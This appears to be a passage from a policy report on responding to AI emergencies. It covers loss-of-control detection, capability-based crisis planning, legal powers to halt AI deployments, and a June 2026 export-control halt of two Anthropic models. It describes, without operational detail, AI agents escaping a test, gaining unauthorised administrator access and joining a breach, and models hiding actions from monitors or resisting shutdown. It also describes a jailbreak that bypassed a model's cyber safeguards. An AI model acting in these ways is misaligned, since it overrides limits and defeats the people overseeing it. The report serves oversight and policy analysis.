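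To detect these emergencies, Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. They also recommend better tests, tracking of computing resources, mandatory incident reporting, and protected channels through which developers' employees can raise concerns. Of these measures, mandatory reporting would have helped least in July 2026, because a company can report only what it knows about, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not know that anything had happened. The employees who saw agents reaching the internet in May could have used a protected channel to warn a public body much earlier, if they had thought the matter serious enough.

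Escalation requires a rule about who must be told of a finding and what happens next. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. A simple rule might require staff to pause a test and call a named senior person whenever an agent gets outside its permitted network, whatever they think the agent was trying to do. Under such a rule, the people who handled the alert of 27 June would not have had to judge how dangerous the agents were before raising the alarm. Pausing a test is much less disruptive than suspending a service that millions of people use, so developers can set this threshold low.

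Late detection can lengthen the later steps as well. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Something like this happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems by 19 July. Staff had to rebuild some of those systems after cutting the agents off. Adding up the steps in a time budget treats them as independent, so it understates what a body gains from earlier detection.

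### Planning without knowing which emergency will come

A time budget has to be based on a scenario, and using only the most likely one is risky. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. British planners prepared for influenza and did not anticipate how often people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A plan that relies on finding and isolating sick people is much less effective when people without symptoms also spread the virus. The weakness, as the Blavatnik School identified, was that planners had not checked the plan against a different disease. Influenza was still a sensible threat to prepare for, and nobody could have named the new virus in advance.

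*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the British case to argue against a method it calls "predict-then-act", in which a government ranks threats by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. The paper argues that the method suits AI badly because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. The UK's national risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged extremely unlikely, and treats AI as a long-running source of risk, not a possible sudden emergency. In capability-based planning, which defence and civil emergency planners already use, a government instead works out what it must be able to do across many different emergencies.

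The method begins with a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyberattacks involving AI. They varied each class along three axes with two values each, giving eight combinations per class. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether someone intended the outcome, whether access to the capability was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted autonomously or a human approved the decisive step. The Hugging Face breach would count as unintended and autonomous. Stating the axes in advance makes it harder to fill the library with whatever threat is fashionable. An American list of 15 emergency scenarios from the 2000s included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from it.

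A capability in this scheme is an action combined with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters judge each capability in each scenario, starting with three yes/no questions, or gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because no realistic substitute exists?

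The team then gives two ratings on three-point scales. Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major). Externalities (X), the harm that using the capability does to others, run from 1 (low) to 3 (severe). The team also grades each scenario's severity (S) from 1 (national) to 3 (existential, meaning humanity's survival is at stake).

A decision rule turns these judgements into priorities. For each capability, it gives the share of scenarios that meet a stated condition:

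| Decision rule | Condition a scenario must meet | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, E at least 2, X at most 2 | Capabilities that often help and rarely do severe harm |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X at most 2 | Capabilities that can change the course of a crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E at least 2, X = 1 | Capabilities that cost the state money and effort but spare others |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, E at least 2 | Capabilities with no substitute |
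| Worst-case | Necessary, E at least 2, S = 3 | Capabilities with no substitute in the most severe scenarios |

Suppose raters assess a power to cut off a model's computing supply across eight scenarios. It applies in six and is at least partly effective in five of those, but in one of the five it would severely harm other users. Its no-regret score is therefore 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. If it would change the course of the crisis in only one scenario, without severe harm, its decisive-only score is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. A government that wants broadly useful tools might build it, while one that wants only decisive tools might not.

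The team has tried the method on a small scale, rating 13 of 65 capabilities at most twice each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, while containing deployed models rose to 0.32, the highest score. Coordination was useful in many scenarios but seldom decided the outcome by itself.

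The raters judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. In loss-of-control scenarios, they judged up to 12 indispensable at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". But 12 is the highest count for any scenario, and it comes from a few people's judgements about emergencies that no government has yet faced, so it is weak evidence that partial preparation is worthless. It is still a reason to look for missing capabilities.

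The pilot has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The team both built the scenarios and rated the capabilities, so its assumptions affect both. A full exercise with 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would need 1,820 judgements from each complete set of raters, and expert time is scarce. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids forecasting, but the result still depends on the mix of scenarios. Adding three more cyberattacks to the library, for example, would raise the score of every tool that helps against cyberattacks. The ratings also describe what a generic competent government could do, so each country would still have to check which capabilities it has.

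Yes/no gates also hide differences in speed. A body that verifies a warning in 72 hours and one that does it in 36 may both count as having the capability, although in the four-day attack above the faster one prevents four times as much damage. The two methods work best together. The ratings help a body choose which capabilities to hold, and a time budget for each important scenario sets how quickly each capability must work. Some gaps can be closed quickly and easily. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, so that a worried employee or a hacked company would at least know whom to call. They deliberately leave triggers out of the method, so a government that adopts it must still decide which finding would allow that institution to act.

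## Writing a legal power to halt a deployment

A finding can lead to a quick response only if the law already specifies what an official may do about it. The COVID-19 pandemic is a well-documented example of how the wording of an emergency power affects how quickly officials act.

### Emergency approval of COVID-19 tests

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January 2020, and needed laboratory tests that no regulator had yet approved. After facing the same problem during the 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korea had changed its rules so that officials could authorise unapproved test kits in an emergency. On 27 January, when the country had only four confirmed cases, health officials met more than 20 diagnostics companies at a Seoul railway station and promised them a fast review. They authorised the first kit on 4 February. By the end of the month, laboratories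 could run more than 10,000 tests a day.

The United States had held a similar power since 2004, and it authorised its first test on the same day, 4 February. The authorisation covered only a test made by the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and within days state laboratories found that one of the test's components gave unreliable results. Many hospital and university laboratories could make their own tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily allowed this without prior approval, but the emergency declaration meant they now needed an authorisation. On 24 February the public health laboratories asked the FDA to let them use their own tests. The FDA relaxed its policy for qualified laboratories on 29 February, 25 days after the first authorisation.

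Both countries had a power in advance, so that does not explain the difference between them. South Korea used its power to bring in many suppliers, while the American rules relied on one supplier and blocked the alternatives until the policy changed. This compares only two countries, but the dates show which American rule caused the delay, and a drafter could have found it beforehand by asking what would happen if the first test failed.

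Unlike these powers, which permitted an activity, a halt order forbids one. A company that wants approval for its test has an incentive to hand over data quickly, while a company that faces a halt order may dispute the evidence or comply only in part. A law on halt orders therefore needs rules on evidence, appeals, penalties and checks that an approval scheme can mostly do without. It must also account for the effect of delay, because an AI model keeps running until the regulator acts, whereas laboratories could not test until the FDA did.

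### Three designs

Three texts show how differently a legislature can write such a power.

The first is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026. It would let the government order a halt at once and the company challenge it afterwards. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

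Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would require the government to persuade a court before a deployment could be halted. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page discussion draft that has an empty findings section and several blanks, and that never mentions Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has since confirmed that Anthropic shared it with a few congressional offices. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, so the comparison below applies to the 29 September version.

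Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the three already in force, and the Commission has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the EU's latest amendments to the Act, which did not change this article.

| Clause | H.R. 9917 | Anthropic's leaked draft | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred: interference with a shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A provider must comply with its duties, an evaluation raises serious concern, or withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" |
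| Covered systems | Computing for development worth over $100 million, and a company that earns at least $500 million a year from the system | More than 10²⁵ training operations, with a $500 million revenue test | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission |
| Measures | Suspend accounts, cut off users, stop the model or shut it down | Block release or use | Mitigate risks, restrict, withdraw or recall |
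| Duration | No end date | 45 days at first | No end date |
| Evidence | The Secretary's own determination | A detailed case, which the court judges afresh | An evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk |
| Appeal | After the order, which stays in force | Court review comes before the order | Usually a hearing first, and the EU courts afterwards |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Amounts left blank | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

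### Trigger

Each of the two American texts would allow action in cases where the other would not. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred before issuing an order. Suppose an AI safety institute finds that a newly released model gives working instructions for making a dangerous virus. If nobody has used them, and the model has not concealed anything or escaped control, there is no covered incident and no basis for an order. The sponsors' summary, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause applies only after an incident.

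Anthropic's draft could cover the virus case, because it lets the government act on a risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that the harm thresholds match those in California's laws. If an agent hid its actions from a monitoring tool and nobody could say what it was doing, H.R. 9917 would allow an order, since only one of its four kinds of incident has a harm threshold. But Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that the agent imminently threatened a disaster.

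H.R. 9917 also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly, to cover any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a shopping assistant that buys the wrong product. The bill limits the harm from this broad definition by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident, but a company could not easily predict which faults might lead to an order.

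Article 93 has the loosest wording. The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models) only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such condition, although these measures are harsher. General EU law still requires the Commission to act proportionately.

A better trigger would combine the two American approaches. The law could allow a narrow, short measure on credible evidence of a serious incident or an imminent risk, and require stronger evidence for a full shutdown. It could also list events that always count as credible evidence, such as an agent operating outside its permitted network or a system resisting an instruction to stop, so that officials have less to debate when a crisis begins.

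### Covered systems

A law needs a size threshold, because few governments want emergency powers over every piece of software. The simplest measures are the computing power used in training and the company's revenue, but both can miss dangerous systems.

H.R. 9917 covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at current American cloud prices. If prices halve, a model that cost $150 million to train counts as a $75 million model and is no longer covered, although it is just as dangerous. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to update the definitions every year. Anthropic's draft avoids the problem by setting its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, as Rijo pointed out. In the policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less computing, and suggested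 that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's internal systems are. A developer could spend years building a powerful system before selling anything, and H.R. 9917 would not apply to it until the year after its revenue from such technology passed $500 million. Anthropic's framework has an alternative test that would cover this developer if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

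Open-weight models need separate treatment. H.R. 9917 applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar means, so it could cover a large cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers. It may not cover a developer that only publishes the weights. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to "recall" a model, a term from product safety law, but a recall has little effect once users have downloaded copies. A legislature could instead require notice before publication, with enough time to test the model and issue an order.

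### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), decides whether to issue an order in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no deadline for this consultation and has no provision for when one of these officials cannot be reached. Congress could easily add a named deputy for each official and let the Secretary consult after issuing the order when a delay of hours would matter.

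Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide whether to halt a deployment. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

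*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino defended the draft. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse, but conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the intended process to how courts already handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

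Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that errors with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should halt first and argue later. He added that Cimino's comparison to US workplace safety law supports this. Under that law, the government can ask a court to restrain an imminent danger, and the court can grant a temporary order without notifying the company. The order lasts at most five days, during which the company can be heard.

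The workplace model suggests that the choice between an official and a judge matters less than whether a deployment can be halted while the dispute continues. An on-call judge who hears only from the government and needs only credible evidence could act within hours, while one who must resolve every technical dispute afresh could take weeks. In the four-day attack used earlier to set a time budget, a two-day hearing would allow half of the damage. The same hearing would do little harm if the release were still a month away. A legislature could therefore reasonably require a court's approval to block a planned release but let an official issue a short initial order halting a running system.

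The government also needs a way to get evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators that the developers choose and pay must report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Mowshowitz warned that these evaluators may be the government's only source of information from inside a company. H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary demand documents and testimony, but this power would be more useful in an investigation than in a decision on the first night of a crisis.

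In the EU, the AI Office gathers evidence for the Commission, which has exclusive jurisdiction over the rules for general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. This process suits slow problems, such as weak safeguards that need months of work. Article 93 does not require the dialogue, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency, but no clause sets a time limit for any step.

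### Graded measures

Officials hesitate to use a power if the only option is to shut down a service that millions of people depend on. H.R. 9917 addresses this by directing the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare a range of measures. These include throttling a system (limiting how many requests it handles or how much computing it uses), disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

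The right measure depends on how the harm occurs. If one customer's agent is attacking hospitals, suspending that account may be enough, without disrupting other customers. If any user can get the same result with a simple prompt, the developer may need to disable the agent's ability to run programs. A full suspension makes sense when nobody knows how the system is causing harm, or when it resists control. Moving users to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault, so someone has to test for the fault first.

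H.R. 9917 also requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did). Without this clause, a company could comply by deleting the system, and investigators would never learn what had happened.

### Duration and appeal

An order under H.R. 9917 has no end date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. An official who made a mistake could therefore leave the order in place by ignoring the request to reconsider.

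Under the opposite rule, an order ends if the agency does not respond, so an overworked agency could let a dangerous system back into use by missing a deadline. A drafter could avoid both problems by limiting the first order to a short fixed period, such as 72 hours, and letting a court extend it on new evidence. The 45 days in Anthropic's draft would suit such an extension better than a first order.

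EU law allows something similar. According to a recital in the AI Act (Springlex, 2024), providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. When the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission could write an internal procedure for this exception now, so its lawyers don't have to work out the conditions during an emergency.

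### Penalties and proof that the switch works

A fine deters a company only if disobeying costs more than obeying. The $20 million a day in H.R. 9917 adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company whose halted system brings in more revenue than that could find it cheaper to pay. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. The American fine would take 75 days to reach that amount. Anthropic's June framework also tied fines to global revenue and raised them for repeat violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Fines under H.R. 9917 would come too late to stop an attack, because the Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing one. The bill also lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to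 enforce the law directly.

A company may fail to stop its own system even when it wants to. After OpenAI began to contain the Hugging Face breach, it needed five more days to stop its main model completely, and it still missed one version. H.R. 9917 would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a system, confirm that they have carried out an order, and submit to an audit or inspection afterwards. But the bill would excuse a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could try to rely on this clause.

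It would be useful for developers to prove before an emergency that they can halt a deployment. The regulator could require each developer to keep a list of every running version, including those used only inside the company, and to stop one of them on request while an inspector times it. The regulator could then use the measured time in its planning.

California may move in this direction, since its November recommendations include verified shutdown protocols and the emergency shutdown authority. The Governor of California also lists a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The legislature would still have to decide the trigger, the appeal and most of the other choices above. Federal law could also block such a power, because Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Cimino has said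 a revision will make it clearer that states can regulate a developer's capacity to shut a model down.

### Testing H.R. 9917 on the Hugging Face breach

Press coverage presented the bill as a response to the breach. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), for example, described OpenAI's escaped model as the trigger. The breach may explain when Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, but not how they wrote it, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, six days before OpenAI itself connected its agents to the attack. As one would expect from that timing, the bill fits the case badly.

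The main obstacle is the exclusion for tests. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and as Broadband Breakfast noted, this one began inside an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent on the open internet has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test continued wherever the agents went. A court might eventually agree with the government, but officials would have had to act on the first night without knowing how it would rule.

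It is also unclear whether the bill covers the model, because OpenAI had not released it. The bill applies to companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million from it. OpenAI's other products could bring the company within the law, but if the definition applies to each system separately, a model with no customers or revenue is outside it.

If the bill had applied, the Secretary would have had to rely on one of the triggers without a harm threshold, because the breach killed nobody and damage of $100 million seems unlikely. Loss of control is the most plausible trigger, since the agents got past restrictions without permission. The government would also have had to hear about the incident in time, and the bill gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. Counting from 19 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the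 deadline would have been 3 August, three weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI announced the incident voluntarily on 21 July, before that deadline. Even if the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, one day before the attack ended.

Three changes would fix most of this. The exclusion for tests could end as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. The definition of a covered system could include models that a company uses or tests internally. A first notice could be due within hours, and the full report after 15 days.

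Neither of the other designs would have worked much better. Anthropic's draft applies even before a release, because it defines a developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a sufficiently large model. But Commerce would have needed to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its power to withdraw a model only covers models already on the market.

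In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. This would extend government control to the earlier stage at which the OpenAI agents escaped, but a power over training runs would still need a separate rule for tests that go wrong.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

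Even a well-written law leaves an official with a difficult decision when a report may be false. A simple calculation can help. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, c the cost of a halt per day to the developer and its users, T the number of days until a review, and H the harm that the halt would avert if the threat is real. The halt costs c × T whether or not the threat is real, and it prevents p × H of harm on average. The official should therefore halt the system when:

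p > cT / H

A body that can review its halt orders quickly can justify acting on much weaker evidence. Suppose a halt costs $20 million a day and could avert $5 billion in harm. If the review comes after 3 days, the halt costs $60 million, so it is justified when the probability of harm is above 1.2% (60 ÷ 5,000). If the review comes after 18 days, the halt costs $360 million, and the probability must be above 7.2%.

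These thresholds are far below what a court would normally regard as proof. If the probability of harm were exactly 1.2%, about 82 of every 83 halts would be false alarms, and the 83 halts together would cost about as much as the single disaster they prevented. A court that required the harm to be more likely than not would set the threshold at 50%, which, with these figures, would be right only for a halt of 125 days.

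Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could take seven days to answer a petition, which by the same calculation gives a threshold probability of 2.8%. A 45-day order under Anthropic's draft, with no earlier review, would need a probability of 18%. A slow decision also raises the threshold, because it leaves less harm to avert. If half of the $5 billion in damage occurs before the order, the threshold for a 3-day halt doubles to 2.4%.

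An official who can take a smaller measure should require stronger evidence before ordering a full halt. If disabling one function costs only $2 million a day and averts $4 billion of the $5 billion in harm, doing so for three days is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 0.15%. A full halt would cost another $54 million and avert the other $1 billion, so adding it is worthwhile only above 5.4%. If a full halt were the only option, it would be worthwhile above 1.2%.

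The rule assumes that the review can tell a real threat from a false alarm. If it can't, scheduling it early gains the official very little. Suppose the attack would do its $5 billion in damage evenly over 18 days. A 3-day halt with no extension would avert only $833 million, and its threshold would be 7.2%, the same as for the 18-day halt. The early review helps because officials can lift the halt if the threat is false and extend it if the threat is real. With a perfectly reliable review, the threshold is about 1.3%, slightly above the original figure because a real threat requires 15 more days of halt.

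The rule leaves out several other considerations. It treats one large loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total, although a society may give up more to avoid a disaster it cannot recover from. It puts deaths and lost income on one scale, so someone must decide how to weigh one against the other. A halt can endanger people if a hospital depends on the system. The daily cost of a halt may also rise as customers leave for good, and repeated false alarms make companies and the public less willing to cooperate next time. The figures also exclude the risk that a government invents a threat to punish a company, which needs separate safeguards.

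The probability is the hardest number to estimate. In the earlier false-alarm example, an unchecked report had a 0.2% chance of being real, which was too low to justify either halt, but passing the checks raised that to about 9%, enough to justify both. Verification therefore matters even when the threshold is low, and officials need some record of how often their checks have been wrong. A law could require an official who signs a halt order to record their estimates of p, c, T and H when signing. A court could then see what the official believed, and after a few orders the regulator could compare its estimates with what happened.

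## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government halted two frontier models using export controls, which normally limit what American companies may send abroad. It had no law written for halting models. Stopping the models took about a day, and lifting the order took another 18 days.

### From the warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

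Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, called administration officials on Thursday night after its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday but could not persuade it to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

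The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", as News Times (2026) reported. That term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models running. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

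### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS often makes licensing rules in public and invites comments, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

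Unlike a chip maker, which knows who its buyers are, Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer in Chicago is a foreign person. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, a problem that the law firm Greenberg Traurig raised with its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for a violation. Although the government had not ordered a general shutdown, that was the only way Anthropic could be sure of obeying that night.

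The rule was also too narrow, because an American criminal could have kept using the model and the bypass even if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones. The order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said the department had never used that power before. A clause in the export regulations also lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence services. The clause covers a set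 group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the model stays on the servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and Mayer Brown noted that companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

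Rozenshtein nevertheless found the government's authority plausible when he wrote on 15 June, before the full letter was public. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items. A model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter controlled the models themselves and did not identify any such items. The essay also considers whether Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

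Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said its platform depended on Fable 5 and asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under several statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so Legion no longer needed the injunction. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. In another emergency, a developer might keep its model running and go to court first, and uncertainty about the government's powers could then cause a far longer delay.

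### What each side said about the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a more specific reason. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so the government used export controls as a last resort. An administration official told Axios the government did not see other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

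Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the bypass narrow and said that the flaws exposed in other software were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours with Anthropic trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

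Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They had a practical reason, since defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do.

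The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the reported technique could do, although most of it comes from the company or from people it showed the report to. It does not settle whether a worse jailbreak was about to appear. Amazon's report convinced officials that one was, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Tests on older models cannot show how soon someone will break a newer model's safeguards, and Anthropic thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

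### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement for that model. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, probably because officials could individually approve its small number of known users, which they could not do with the public.

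Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, inform the government of malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As reported, the commitments have no deadlines or measurable standards, so it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had broken one. The commitment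 on future models also gives the government influence over products that the June order did not cover.

As a technical fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before.

### The five response steps

The government and Anthropic were fast at everything except establishing whether the danger justified the order and deciding when to end it.

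| Step | What happened | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Amazon's researchers found the bypass and Amazon called officials | Two days after release | Fast |
| Verify | Officials, Anthropic and Amazon examined the evidence, mostly after the order | About two weeks | Slow |
| Decide | Lutnick imposed the licence requirement | Less than a day after Amazon's call | Fast |
| Carry out | Anthropic disabled both models for all customers | Under five hours | Fast, but much broader than the order |
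| Review | Lutnick eased the order, then withdrew it | 14 days, then 18 days | Slow, with no deadline |

The government found out quickly because another company happened to be testing the model and knew senior officials. A small security firm with the same finding might have spent days looking for someone to tell.

Anthropic carried out the order in much less time than the five days OpenAI took to stop its main model after the Hugging Face breach. But Anthropic only had to cut off its customers, while OpenAI had to find every internal use of a model. Neither the government nor Anthropic has described an independent check that all access by foreign staff had stopped.

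Officials acted before they had finished verifying the report, and their first measure made a product unavailable to everyone. Under the threshold rule set out earlier, the probability of harm must be six times as high to justify an 18-day halt as to justify a 3-day halt.

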